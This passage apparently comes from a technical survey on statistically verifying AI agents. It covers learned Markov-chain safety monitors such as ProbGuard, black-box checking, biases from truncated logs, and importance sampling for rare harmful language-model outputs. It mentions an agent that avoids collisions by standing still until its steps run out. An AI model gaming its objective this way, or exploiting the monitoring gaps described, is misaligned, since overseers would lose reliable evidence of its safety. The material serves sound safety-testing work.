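Sampling can still search for bad cases by trying many schedulers. But a scheduler may react to everything that has happened so far, so a complete list of its choices can be as large as the system itself. Legay and colleagues avoid storing this list by giving each scheduler a number. At each choice, the program combines that number with the history of the run and seeds a random number generator with the result, which then picks the option. A scheduler therefore always makes the same choice after the same history.

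Testing each extra scheduler adds another chance of a false alarm, just as testing each extra rule does. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% across 100 supplier strategies, each test must have an error rate of 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%. A search that finds no dangerous strategy also provides little evidence about the strategies it did not try. Over ten hours of waiting, a supplier who decides each hour whether to press has 1,024 possible plans, and in only one of them does the supplier press every hour.

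Correlations can also be unknown, for example when we don't know how often two detectors miss the same payments. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper limits on the probability of a policy violation that hold whatever the correlations are. If two detectors each miss 1% of forbidden payments, the upper limit on the probability that both miss a given forbidden payment would be 1%. If they failed independently, that probability would be 0.01%.

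### Trained agents in formal environments

If the environment is modelled as a Markov decision process, the agent can act as its scheduler. The agent picks the option in every state, so no open choices remain and the result is a Markov chain. Researchers first used this approach for small neural networks trained by trial and error. Deep statistical model checking samples runs of such an agent in its environment. The tool MoGym does this for formally modelled environments, while COOL-MC uses Storm to calculate probabilities exactly.

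*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends the tool COOL-MC to language models. The tool describes the current state in words, prompts the language model for an action, and adds the states that could follow. It repeats this for each new state, so it builds only the part of the environment that the agent can reach.

One test environment was a frozen lake of 16 squares with four holes. The agent tries to reach a goal but moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, and otherwise slips sideways. Four of five small language models fell into the water with a probability of 96% to 98%, compared with 18% for a conventionally trained network. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of zero, but it could never reach the goal, because the tool found only four reachable states for it and the shortest route covers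 seven squares.

These results are exact, but they apply only to an agent that had no memory of earlier steps and, because its random seeds were fixed, always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The calculation therefore covers the randomness of the ice but not of the language model. It can also be slow, because the tool must query the model in every reachable state. One model took more than four hours on the lake's 17 states and exceeded the five-hour limit in a simple stock-market environment.

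In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues identify the broader limit that MoGym and COOL-MC both need the environment written in a formal modelling language. Most environments used in AI research are ordinary programs that show only what happens after each action. PyDSMC works with any program that follows a common interface called Gymnasium, but it returns an estimate with a confidence interval instead of an exact answer. Its default intervals use the normal approximation, which fails when violations are rare, so its Clopper–Pearson option is the better choice for testing a safety rule.

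### Learning the chain from runs

Even if a complete model of a language-model agent is infeasible, as Bhardwaj argues, a tester can learn a much smaller one from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns such a model and uses it to predict violations while the agent is working, so that a monitor can intervene before they happen. The method, as revised in 2026, has four parts.

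An expert chooses a few predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the situation. For a household robot that must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long, the predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each combination of true and false values is one state, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ states. The expert also rules out impossible states and transitions.

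The program learns the chain by translating recorded runs into these states and counting the moves between them. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off at 184 steps. The stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability of that move is 16.85%. The program normally adds 1 to the count of each move that the expert allows, so that an allowed move isn't treated as impossible just because it never appeared in the runs.

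At each step, the monitor looks up the current state and queries PRISM for the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from there.

The monitor intervenes if the probability of staying safe is below a chosen safety threshold, so a higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. The monitor can stop the agent, or it can add a warning to the agent's prompt and let the agent reconsider.

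Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older small model:

| Intervention | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
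| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept task completion at 80.4% of its original level. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.3 kept task completion about as high but left twice as much unsafe behaviour as warnings did. The strictest setting was the safest, largely because the agent completed so few tasks.

They also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor warned of every violation, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and raised no false alarms on safe drives. At a threshold of 0.5, it raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives, and at 0.7 on all of them.

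### How many runs a learned chain needs

Each chain in these experiments came from only 30 runs, which would be far too few for the payment agent. With a true p of 0.5%, all 30 runs will probably be free of violations, and they will contain about 60 hours of waiting, half of which end in approval. If the program uses the raw counts, the learned chain contains no path to a violation and p comes out as zero. If it adds 1 to each allowed move, p comes out as 6.2%. The data have almost no influence on either estimate.

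Wang and colleagues calculated how many runs would guarantee an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence. For the one property that the monitor checks, the driving chains need 185 to 1,016 runs. The lower figure is no better than ordinary sampling, since Hoeffding's inequality also gives 185 runs for estimating a single probability to within ten points without a chain. An error of ten points is also too large for testing a 1% threshold. By the same inequality, estimating the probability to within half a point requires 73,778 runs.

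A stronger guarantee covers the whole family of properties that the theory allows, and doesn't assume that unseen moves are impossible. It requires 530 to about 100,000 runs for the household agent and an impractical number for the car, because the car stays in one state for so long. The payment chain shows this effect on a small scale. Its x(waiting) is the hourly chance of a violation divided by the chance of leaving "waiting". When the agent leaves half the time, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the hourly chance of a violation changes the result by 0.02 points. If it left only 0.1% of the time, the same error would change the result by ten points. The car stays in its current state more than 99.9% of the time, which magnifies small errors by a factor of 10 million to 100 million. The number of observations needed grows with the square of that factor.

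### Why the predicates matter

Both guarantees compare the learned chain with a true chain over the same states and assume that such a chain exists, so neither protects against a poor choice of predicates. More runs bring the learned probabilities closer to the true ones, but they don't add a distinction that the predicates left out.

Suppose the company uses the predicate "a manager has approved a payment", without specifying which payment. If "unsafe" means paying while that predicate is false, the chain will never count a payment made under another payment's approval as a violation.

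Leaving history out of the states causes a subtler error. Suppose the agent never pays early in its first three hours of waiting, but has a 1.6% chance of doing so in every later hour. Only an eighth of all waiting hours come after the third, so the average is 0.2% an hour, the same as in the original table. A chain with a single "waiting" state still gives the correct violation probability of 0.4% for an agent that has just asked, but it also gives 0.4% for an agent in its fourth hour, whose true risk is 3.2%. The overall violation probability is correct, but a monitor that uses the chain to decide when to intervene underestimates the risk eightfold once the agent has waited three hours.

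Testers can check whether a Markov chain is a suitable model of an agent's runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known. It then compares the chain's predicted times to success with those in runs not used to fit it. In seven controlled sets of runs, the predicted and observed success rates differed by at most 5.3 percentage points at any number of steps. An error of that size is small enough for forecasting whether an agent will finish its task, but too large for showing that it breaks a rule in under 1% of runs. The method has not yet been applied to raw runs from the standard agent benchmarks.

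Software can also choose the predicates. AgentGuard (Koohestani, 2025) learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs, but developers must define the states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces these manual definitions with a decision tree built from the distinctions that best predict the agent's next tool call. In a trial with a file-handling agent, the system detected unusual runs but also flagged many normal ones, apparently because some states still merged different behaviour. A planned step to split such states automatically is unfinished.

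A good predictor of the next tool call may also miss what matters for safety, since the agent may call the same payment tool with or without the right approval. The prototype calculates only the best cases over all possible tool choices, which are the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure, but a safety claim requires the highest probability of failure.

### Chains built from a language model's own probabilities

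At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. A tester who can read these probabilities can build a Markov chain without estimating its probabilities from runs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a chain in which each state is a piece of text and each transition adds a token. It then uses the model checker Storm to check properties written in PCTL, the logic that puts probability bounds on what happens in a run.

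A model may have tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, so the tool keeps only the most likely ones at each step. It stops once their probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 80%, or once it has a fixed number of them, such as 15. It assigns the remaining probability to a final state called "rest", which it does not explore.

The tool calculated a 3.65% probability that Mistral 7B, starting from "The player won because", would lean towards male terms within five tokens. The chain had about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The 3.65% is only a lower limit because the chain discards some possible text, which may also contain male terms. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 33%. In a shorter test with another model, keeping many more tokens raised the result from 0.4% to 0.5%.

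A safety rule needs an upper limit on violations rather than a lower one. The company could get an upper limit by counting everything in "rest" as a violation, but "rest" can hold up to 67% of the probability, so the limit would be far above any useful threshold. A payment agent also writes much more than five tokens in a run. Its next input depends on how the bank, the manager and the supplier respond, and the language model does not give probabilities for those responses.

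## What can be concluded without a model?

Without a model, the company has to rely on runs of the agent, and how much it can conclude depends on how it gets them. If it can start the payment agent whenever it likes, it can choose the number of runs and so control both error rates. If it has only a log of past runs, it can't collect more when the evidence is weak, and runs that stopped early may not show whether the agent meets the specification. Experimenting on the agent can also produce an approximate model, which is good at finding violations but can't show that there are none.

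### Three kinds of access

| Access | Example | What the company can test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on demand | It starts the agent on simulated invoices as often as it likes | How often whole runs break the rule, by any fixed-size or sequential test |
| Runs on demand and restarts | It can also return the agent to the moment a large invoice arrived | How likely a violation is from that moment on |
| Recorded runs only | It has last year's log | Whether the log supports the claim that violations are rare, and how strongly |

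The term "black box" is used for different levels of access to a system. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* applies it to a simulator that the tester can start at will, while *"Black-Box" Probabilistic Verification* (Younes, 2004) applies it to a system that the tester cannot run.

Restarts let the company test requirements about particular moments, such as the 98% requirement on asking for approval within ten steps of a large invoice. If the company restarts the agent 149 times from one such moment and the agent asks in time every time, the company can be 95% confident that the requirement holds for that moment.

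A language-model agent is fairly easy to restart because much of its memory is the text of the run so far. The tester restores that text and a saved copy of the environment. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used restarts to find where a coding agent went wrong in 60 failed runs. It continued each run many times from different points to estimate how the chance of success changed along the way. The decisive step came a median of 27% of the way through the run.

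A tester who can't save the environment's state can try to replay the run instead. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does this with agents accessible only through a chat window. To test a particular situation, a language model starts a new session and re-enacts the conversation that leads to it. The agent may answer differently the second time, so the tester has to check that each replay reached that situation.

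### What a log can show

*Statistical Model Checking of Black-Box Probabilistic Systems* (Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, 2004) studies systems already in use that testers can only watch. The method checks each recorded run against the rule and compares the share of runs that break it with the threshold. It reports its answer with a p-value, which is the chance of getting results at least as favourable to that answer if the true share were just on the other side of the threshold. A low p-value therefore means strong support for the answer.

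Suppose the company has a log of 500 runs and wants to know whether its agent breaks the payment rule in at most 1% of them:

| Violations in 500 runs | Better-supported answer | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 1% | 0.7% |
| 1 | at most 1% | 4.0% |
| 3 | at most 1% | 26% |
| 5 | more than 1% | 56% |
| 10 | more than 1% | 3.1% |

The method gives an answer in all five cases, but the answers for three and five violations have little support. An agent right at the threshold gets either answer about half the time. If the company could run the agent on demand, it could have chosen enough runs to keep both error rates low. Here it has only the runs in the log, so it learns how strong its evidence is only after counting the violations.

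The company can still limit the chance of passing an unsafe agent. If it decides before looking at the log to accept "at most 1%" only when the p-value is 5% or less, an unsafe agent has at most a 5% chance of passing. But it can't control the chance of rejecting a safe agent. If the log held only 200 runs, even a record with no violations would have a p-value of 13%, so no agent could pass.

All this assumes that the log is representative. Younes's 2004 report points out that the tester has to trust whoever provided the runs to make sure of this. If staff kept only the runs that suppliers complained about, the p-values would mean very little.

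### Younes's corrections

*Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* (Younes, 2005) corrected several parts of the method, including how it handles close results. If an event occurs in five of 501 runs, or just under 1%, Sen and colleagues' rule concludes that its probability is below 1%, with a p-value of 61%. The opposite answer has a p-value of 56%. Younes therefore calculates both p-values and reports the answer with the lower one, although neither answer has any real support in this example.

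Two other corrections matter more. A p-value does not limit how often the procedure gives a wrong answer, although Sen and colleagues sometimes treat it as if it did. The agent at the threshold is a counterexample.

They also try to answer questions about particular moments without restarts. When a recorded run passes through a state, they count the rest of that run as a new sample starting from that state. This is valid only if what happened earlier makes no difference to what follows, as in a Markov chain. It would fail for the payment agent whose risk rises after three hours of waiting. Without the Markov assumption, the tester can use only runs with the same history up to that moment, of which there may be just one.

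Younes and Sen's group also disagree about how to combine results for several requirements. Suppose the agent appears from the log to break two requirements, with p-values of 3% and 4%. Sen and colleagues add these and report 7% for the claim that the agent breaks at least one of them, while Younes reports the smaller, 3%. Adding is safer for a company that raises an alarm whenever the reported figure is below 5%, because taking the smaller figure gives it two chances of a false alarm.

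Sen and colleagues reported that their p-value method could be faster than earlier methods, including Younes and Simmons's sequential test. Younes objected that they had picked their sample sizes by hand after earlier trials, whereas a sequential test determines the necessary number automatically. He recommends the sequential test whenever the tester can generate runs, and the p-value method only when the tester has a fixed log.

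### Logs with gaps

A log may also have missing or imprecise entries. Ghosh and André deal with this in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Distributed Systems* by simulating the system many times and keeping only the runs that agree with every surviving entry. If any of these runs is unsafe, they report it as a violation. If they collect enough matching runs and all are safe, they conclude that the logged operation was probably safe too. With their suggested settings, they need 1,145 matching runs without a violation to show that at least 99% of matching runs are safe.

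The method works only if the tester can run the system, so a company that has only the log can't use it. A simulated violation also shows only what could have happened during the gap. If the approval system's records for one afternoon are missing, a company that can run the system might find that its agent could have paid without approval that afternoon, but not whether it did.

### Runs cut short

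Sen and colleagues assume that every recorded run is long enough for a verdict. Younes shows what can go wrong when some are too short. In his example, a system must reach a certain state within 100 time units in at least 90% of runs. The true figure is about 63%, but the tester doesn't know this. All 100 of the tester's recorded runs stop before time 50. In 39 of them the system has reached the state, and in the other 61 it might have reached it later.

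If the tester drops the 61 undecided runs, all 39 remaining runs are successes. A system with a 90% success rate would produce 39 successes in a row only 1.6% of the time (0.9^39), and a worse system even less often. The tester would therefore conclude, on apparently strong evidence, that the system meets a requirement it clearly fails. The error arises because a run stopped before time 50 can be classified as a success but never as a failure, so dropping the undecided runs leaves only successes.

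Younes keeps all 100 runs and considers both extremes. The number of successes could be anything from 39 to 100, so the p-value for "the system meets the requirement" could range from 0.003% to almost 100%. The p-value for the opposite answer has an equally wide range, so the runs don't settle the question. If all 100 runs had been complete and 63 had succeeded, the p-value for "the system fails the requirement" would have been less than one in a trillion.

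### When an agent reaches its limit

Testers often stop AI agents early to save money. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) reports step limits for two coding agents, 40 for RepairAgent and 100 for OpenHands. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* examined 60 failed runs, and the agent had reached its step limit in 44 of them.

For the payment rule, the bias is in the opposite direction from Younes's example. A run that stops early can show a violation, but it can't show that the full run would have been clean. If the company drops undecided runs, violations make up too large a share of the rest. If it counts them as clean, which is easier to do by accident, the agent looks safer than it is.

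In the five-state Markov chain for the payment agent, the violation probability is 0.50%. If the company stops every run after three steps, a quarter of the runs are undecided. Dropping them gives an estimate of 0.53%, and counting them as clean gives 0.40%. Both estimates are close to the true value only because this agent's risk is the same in every hour of waiting. If the risk began only after three hours of waiting, a company that always stopped there would never see the violations that followed, however many runs it made.

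Treating every undecided run as a possible violation avoids the problem, but it makes rare violations hard to rule out. With 500 runs, the company can rule out a violation rate above 1% at 95% confidence only if no more than one run is undecided or shows a violation.

As with an agent that never stops, a better solution is to write the limit into the rule. If the deployed agent also stops after 100 steps and nobody resumes its work, a run that reaches step 100 is complete, and it is clean if it contains no violation. If the deployed agent can continue past step 100, the company can claim only that violations are rare within the first 100 steps.

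The reason a run stops also matters. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) separates runs that reach a step limit from runs that end because software can't read the agent's output. The tester fixes the step limit in advance, from 7 steps on one benchmark to 50 on another, so reaching it gives no information about the outcome beyond what the run has already shown. Unreadable output comes from the agent and may be more likely when the agent is about to break a rule. The study leaves such runs out of its main analysis and reports how many there were, but in a safety test the company should count them as undecided.

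### Sampling on demand with PyDSMC

When the tester can generate complete runs, most of these problems disappear. PyDSMC, a tool by Gros and colleagues for trained agents in Gymnasium environments, runs the agent repeatedly and calculates one number from each run, such as the total reward, the number of steps, or whether there was a collision (1 or 0). The user can specify a precision and let the tool run until the confidence interval is narrow enough, or limit the time or number of runs and accept the resulting precision.

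The tool chooses the interval method automatically, based on which of these two options the user picked, whether the quantity is yes-or-no, bounded or unbounded, and whether the user asked for a sound method. If the user asks for a precision, the choice also depends on whether that precision is absolute or a percentage of the result. In Gros and colleagues' experiments, the sound Clopper–Pearson method needed about twice as many runs as the default normal approximation for a yes-or-no rule. The tool has no sound method for unbounded quantities, such as a financial loss with no upper limit.

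The tool's default interval method failed in one example, where an agent crossed a grid with moving obstacles and did not collide in 1,000 runs. The tool reported a collision probability between 0.0 and 0.0 and stopped, because an interval of zero width meets any precision requirement. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same runs goes up to 0.37%.

The agent also reached its goal in only 49% of runs. Gros and colleagues concluded that it often stood still until it ran out of steps, which is an easy way to avoid collisions. A payment agent that never pays anyone would also have no violations, so the company should report how many tasks the agent completed along with its violations.

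### Why training results are a poor substitute

Many AI researchers report the training curve, which shows the average reward an agent earned while learning, instead of doing separate test runs. Gros and colleagues compared these curves with results from separate evaluation runs. On the benchmarks they show, the two differed so much that each curve mostly lay outside the other's 95% confidence interval. The agent with the highest training score often performed much worse than the best agent that training produced. They found exceptions, but only after looking for them.

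A training curve doesn't reliably show how a trained agent will behave, for three reasons. First, during training the agent tries out actions that it wouldn't otherwise choose. Second, each point on the curve comes from only a few runs. Third, the agent keeps changing over the period whose results are averaged, so the average doesn't describe any single version of the agent.

The last reason also applies to a payment agent that nobody is training. If developers changed its instructions every week last year, the year's log contains runs of about 50 different agents, and the overall share of violations in the log may not match the violation rate of any of them.

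### What it costs to sample a language model

Sampling needs no model of the system, but it needs many runs, and a language model makes each run slow. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, the 20 simulations took 8,917 seconds instead of two when a language model controlled one member of the population, because each simulation called the language model 61 times, at about 7.3 seconds a call.

Twenty simulations were enough only because the measured quantity, the share of contented members, varied little between simulations. A clean-record test of 299 such simulations, run one after another, would take 37 hours. If a language model controlled all of the population's members, about 320, a single simulation would take about 40 hours at the same speed.

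A smaller model would be cheaper but might not work. The study first tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 on the simple task of classifying neighbours as similar or different by calling the right tool. The smallest model often called the wrong tool, and the next smallest got stuck when it had to classify three neighbours at once. Only the two largest passed every check. A smaller model would also make a different agent, so its results would not apply to the original one.

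### Learning an automaton by experiment

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, in *Black Box Checking*, proposed another use for runs on demand in 1999. The tester uses them to build a model of the system and checks the model instead. For the payment agent, the tester would first choose a small set of inputs, such as "a large invoice arrives", "the manager approves", "the manager refuses" and "the supplier presses for payment". The procedure then repeats four steps:

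1. **Learn.** The program tries sequences of inputs and records the agent's responses. If two sequences lead to the same responses to everything it tries next, it treats them as leading to the same state. The result is an automaton.
2. **Check.** A model checker searches the automaton for a path that breaks the rule, such as a large invoice followed by two messages from the supplier and then a payment.
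3. **Confirm.** The program tries that sequence on the real agent. If the agent pays, the tester has found a real violation. If it doesn't, the automaton is wrong, and the program uses the result to correct it.
4. **Compare.** If the automaton has no path that breaks the rule, the program tests further sequences on the real agent, looking for any difference from the automaton. If it finds one, it returns to the first step.

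A false alarm costs little in this procedure, because the program tries every suspected violation on the real system before reporting it.

Many researchers had used a shorter version of black-box checking that checks only the finished automaton. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) compared this with checking every intermediate automaton, using 77 models of real network software and industrial controllers. Where they could learn the full automaton, checking every intermediate one found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries that the shorter version needed.

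Black-box checking also works when the full automaton cannot be obtained. On a set of 30 industrial controllers, it found 94% of the violations of safety rules. One of these systems had 3,966 states, but automata with an average of 29 states were enough to show that it broke five of its 17 rules. On a smaller selection of systems, black-box checking found all the violations, while a more conventional testing method found only about 70%, even with ten times as many tests for each violation.

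These results concern finding violations, not showing that there are none. In most of the experiments, Pellen and colleagues knew the true model and stopped as soon as the learned automaton matched it, which a tester of an unknown system cannot do.

### Why a pass does not carry over to the system

The agent may break the payment rule even if the learned automaton satisfies it and the tester finds no difference between the automaton and the agent. Peleska (2008) calls this the time-bomb problem, where a system can behave correctly for an unknown number of repetitions and then fail. For example, an agent that asks for approval on the first 1,000 invoices of a session but not on the next one passes every shorter test.

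A limit on the number of states would rule out violations that appear only after very long input sequences. If the tester knows that the system has at most n states and the rule's automaton has m, then any possible violation shows up in some sequence of at most n × m inputs. The patent *Directly verifying a black box system* uses this bound for its search. For an agent with ten states and the three-state payment monitor, the bound is 30 inputs.

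Even then, the search can be enormous. Yannakakis (2006) describes a machine that works like a combination lock and reaches its last state only after the one correct sequence of inputs. With d inputs and n states, the tester may have to try d^(n − 1) sequences. For four inputs and ten states, that is 262,144 runs, which would cost at least $1.3 million at Bhardwaj's prices.

Testers usually assume instead that the system has at most k more states than the learned automaton. Under this assumption, some test suites are certain to find any difference, but *Completeness of FSM Test Suites Reconsidered* (Vaandrager, Fiterău-Broştean and Melse, 2024) notes that these suites grow exponentially with k, so only a small k is practical. Some of Pellen and colleagues' systems accept 200 different inputs, which limits k to 2. There is no good reason to assume a small k for a language-model agent, because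 everything it has read in the session can affect its next action.

The comparison step does support a weaker claim. If the tester draws 299 input sequences at random and the agent matches the automaton on all of them, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of sequences drawn this way would reveal a difference. This is the clean-record bound, which cannot establish that something never happens.

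### Black-box checking for random systems

The original procedure assumes that the same inputs always produce the same responses. Given the same inputs, a language-model agent can ask for approval in one run and pay immediately in the next, so no deterministic automaton fits both runs.

*Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2023) extends the procedure to such systems. Its program, ProbBBC, learns a Markov decision process whose choices are the inputs. Unlike ProbGuard, which learns its chain from existing runs, ProbBBC chooses the inputs itself. A model checker then calculates which strategy for choosing inputs makes a given event most likely. For the payment agent, the event would be an unapproved payment, and the strategy might be to have a supplier press the agent every hour. ProbBBC tries this strategy on the real system many times and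 compares the observed frequency of the event with the predicted one. If they differ significantly, it looks for the cause and corrects the model. Otherwise, it also tests random inputs before stopping.

The method's estimates of the highest probability were usually close to the true value on test systems with 16 to 471 states. It requires that the system has a finite number of states and that the tester can reset it and tell from its outputs which state it has moved to. A language-model agent is unlikely to meet the last requirement, because two agents that give the same answer may have read different messages and may act differently later.

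Even when a system meets all three requirements, Shijubo and colleagues prove only that the model eventually becomes correct. They don't say how many runs this takes. The comparison also starts from the hypothesis that the model is right and rejects it only on sufficient evidence, so a small sample can leave a wrong model in place. For a safety claim, the test should instead presume that the model is wrong until there is sufficient evidence that it is right.

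The company can correct this by using the model only to decide what to test. Once ProbBBC has suggested the supplier who presses every hour, the company can simulate that supplier in 299 new runs. If the agent follows the rule in all of them, the company has 95% confidence that the agent breaks it in at most 1% of runs with that supplier, even if the learned model is wrong. The agent might still break the rule more often with a different supplier, for example one who waits until the fourth hour and then claims that the manager has already approved.

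## How are violations found or measured when they are very rare?

A tester can find a rare violation by steering runs towards it. Measuring how often it happens also requires correcting for the steering. Importance sampling does this with weights, and multilevel splitting does it by multiplying the probabilities of intermediate steps. Both can replace hundreds of thousands of plain runs with a few thousand, but both can also miss an entire kind of violation and give an estimate that is far too low. The main 2026 studies on language models tested these methods on single outputs, not on agents that act over many steps.

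### Finding is different from measuring

Falsification is the search for a single run that violates the specification, since one such run disproves the claim that the agent never violates it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) calls studying what rare events look like "exploration" and measuring their probability "estimation".

The success rate of a search doesn't measure the violation probability p, because the search looks for the conditions most likely to cause violations. For example, a search for the most dangerous supplier would select the one who presses every hour and causes violations in 6.1% of runs, even if p is only 0.56% with real suppliers.

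The number of violations found also depends on how many answers the tester samples for each request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

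A search that finds nothing does not, by itself, put a limit on p. Suppose a program writes 10,000 messages pressing the agent to pay, and none of them works. If these had been 10,000 random runs from the test distribution, the 95% upper limit on p would be 0.03%. But the program chose its messages, and a kind it never tried, such as a false claim that the manager approved by phone, might work every time. To get a limit from a failed search, the tester would have to assume something about how likely the search was to find a violation if there was one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can also mislead in the other direction, by finding violations too rare to occur in practice.

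### Search guided by robustness values

Search works best when the tester can tell how close each run came to a violation. For systems with numerical signals, the robustness value of signal temporal logic measures this. For example, if a self-driving car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, the robustness value of a run is the car's smallest distance from any pedestrian during the run, minus 2 metres.

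The tester starts with a simulated pedestrian who steps into the road at a certain time and speed. If the car passes at 3.1 metres, the value is 1.1. The search program changes the time or speed slightly and runs the simulation again. It keeps changes that lower the value, perhaps to 0.4 and then to −0.3, which is a violation. Because the program uses the result of each clean run to choose the next one, it may need dozens of runs where random sampling would need thousands. The search can get stuck where every small change raises the value, so testers usually restart it from several places.

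The same method could find a payment agent that splits invoices, because the total sent without approval can rise gradually towards $1,000. But an approval is either present or missing, so a search for a missing one can't be guided by how close the agent comes to a violation.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why this difficulty is general for text. A useful measure must give informative values to unfinished runs and to runs that end without a violation. The ideal measure would be the probability that the current run will end in a violation, but at the start of a run that probability is p itself, so calculating it means solving the original problem. Summing over all possible continuations is also infeasible. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 50,257 possible tokens at each step, which gives about 10^47 texts of ten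 tokens.

A tester could instead train a program to predict violations, but the program would need examples of them. If one run in a million contains a violation, a million ordinary runs supply about one example. *SCARCE* (2026) learns a measure from a model's internal representations of text or images. On misread handwritten digits, the learned measure's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a tuned hand-made measure. A very large simulation provided the true probabilities for this comparison. Digits are a much easier case than an agent's decisions.

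### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which violations are more common. It then gives each run a weight to undo the change. Let P(x) be the probability of run x under the test distribution and Q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let v(x) be 1 if the run violates the rule and 0 if it does not. Then

p = Σ P(x) v(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × v(x)

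The second sum is an average over runs drawn from the proposal, so the tester can estimate it from n such runs:

estimate = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) v(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

A run that the proposal makes 500 times more likely counts for 1/500 as much. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals p on average over many repeated tests, provided the proposal gives some probability to every violating run that can occur under the test distribution.

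Suppose that suppliers press for payment on 0.1% of invoices, and that the agent breaks the rule in 4% of those runs and never otherwise. Then p is 0.004%, or one in 25,000. The company runs 1,000 tests and has the simulated supplier press in half of them. Each run with a pressing supplier has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 500 runs have such a supplier, and about 20 of these violate the rule, so the estimate is

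20 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.004%

Its typical error is about 22% of p. Plain sampling would need about 510,000 runs for the same precision.

The company can do this without knowing how the agent works internally. The agent behaves the same way under both distributions, so its probabilities cancel in P(x)/Q(x), and the weight depends only on the share of pressing suppliers in each. This works when violations are rare because dangerous conditions are rare. If the agent instead breaks the rule once in 25,000 runs on any invoice, through a chance choice of words, the company must change the agent itself. Calculating the weights then requires the probability of every token under both the original and the changed model.

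### How a poor proposal gives a confident underestimate

Now suppose there is a second kind of violation that the company does not know about. One in 100 of the other invoices is in a foreign currency, and the agent breaks the rule on 2% of these. This adds 0.02% to p, for a total of 0.024%.

The 500 or so test runs without a pressing supplier include about five foreign-currency invoices, so there is a 90% chance that none of them produces a violation. In that case, the company again sees about 20 violations, all with pressing suppliers, and estimates p at 0.004%. A 95% interval calculated from those 20 runs from 0.0025% to 0.0061%, and the true value is about four times the upper end.

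In the other 10% of tests, a foreign-currency violation appears. Its weight is 0.999/0.5, or about 2, which is 1,000 times the weight of the other violations. This raises the estimate to about 0.2%. The estimate is still right on average, but only because a few results that are far too high balance many that are too low, so a company that tests once will probably get an estimate that is too low.

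A common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size, which compares the weights with one another:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size equals the number of runs if all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 if one weight dominates. The 20 violations that the company found all have a weight of 0.002, so their effective sample size is 20. That is the best possible result for this check, yet the estimate is six times too low. Yang and colleagues point out that, in their own method, the weights in a sample cannot reveal violations that the sample missed.

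A proposal that leads to many harmless runs only wastes effort, because those runs count as zero, but one that makes one kind of violation much more common and neglects another gives a wrong answer. Steering towards something that every violation requires is therefore safer. For the payment agent, that could be sending any large payment. Many of those payments would have approval, but the proposal would not favour violations caused by pressure from suppliers over those caused by foreign currency.

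### Importance sampling with language models

The weights are harder to control for long texts, because the weight of a text is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the proposal makes each token of a violating run 1% less likely, the run's weight is 1.65 after 50 tokens and about 23,000 after 1,000. An agent's run can contain thousands of tokens.

Angell and colleagues build their proposal distribution by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that pushes it towards harmful answers. To keep the importance weights stable, they can blend this unsafe version with the original or use it only for the first tokens of an answer. They choose settings that suit a sample of requests. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The reference figures came from plain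 sampling of 10,000 answers to each request, so an estimate of one in 10,000 rests on about one harmful answer. The method also needs examples of harmful behaviour to find the vector, and there may be none for a very rare violation.

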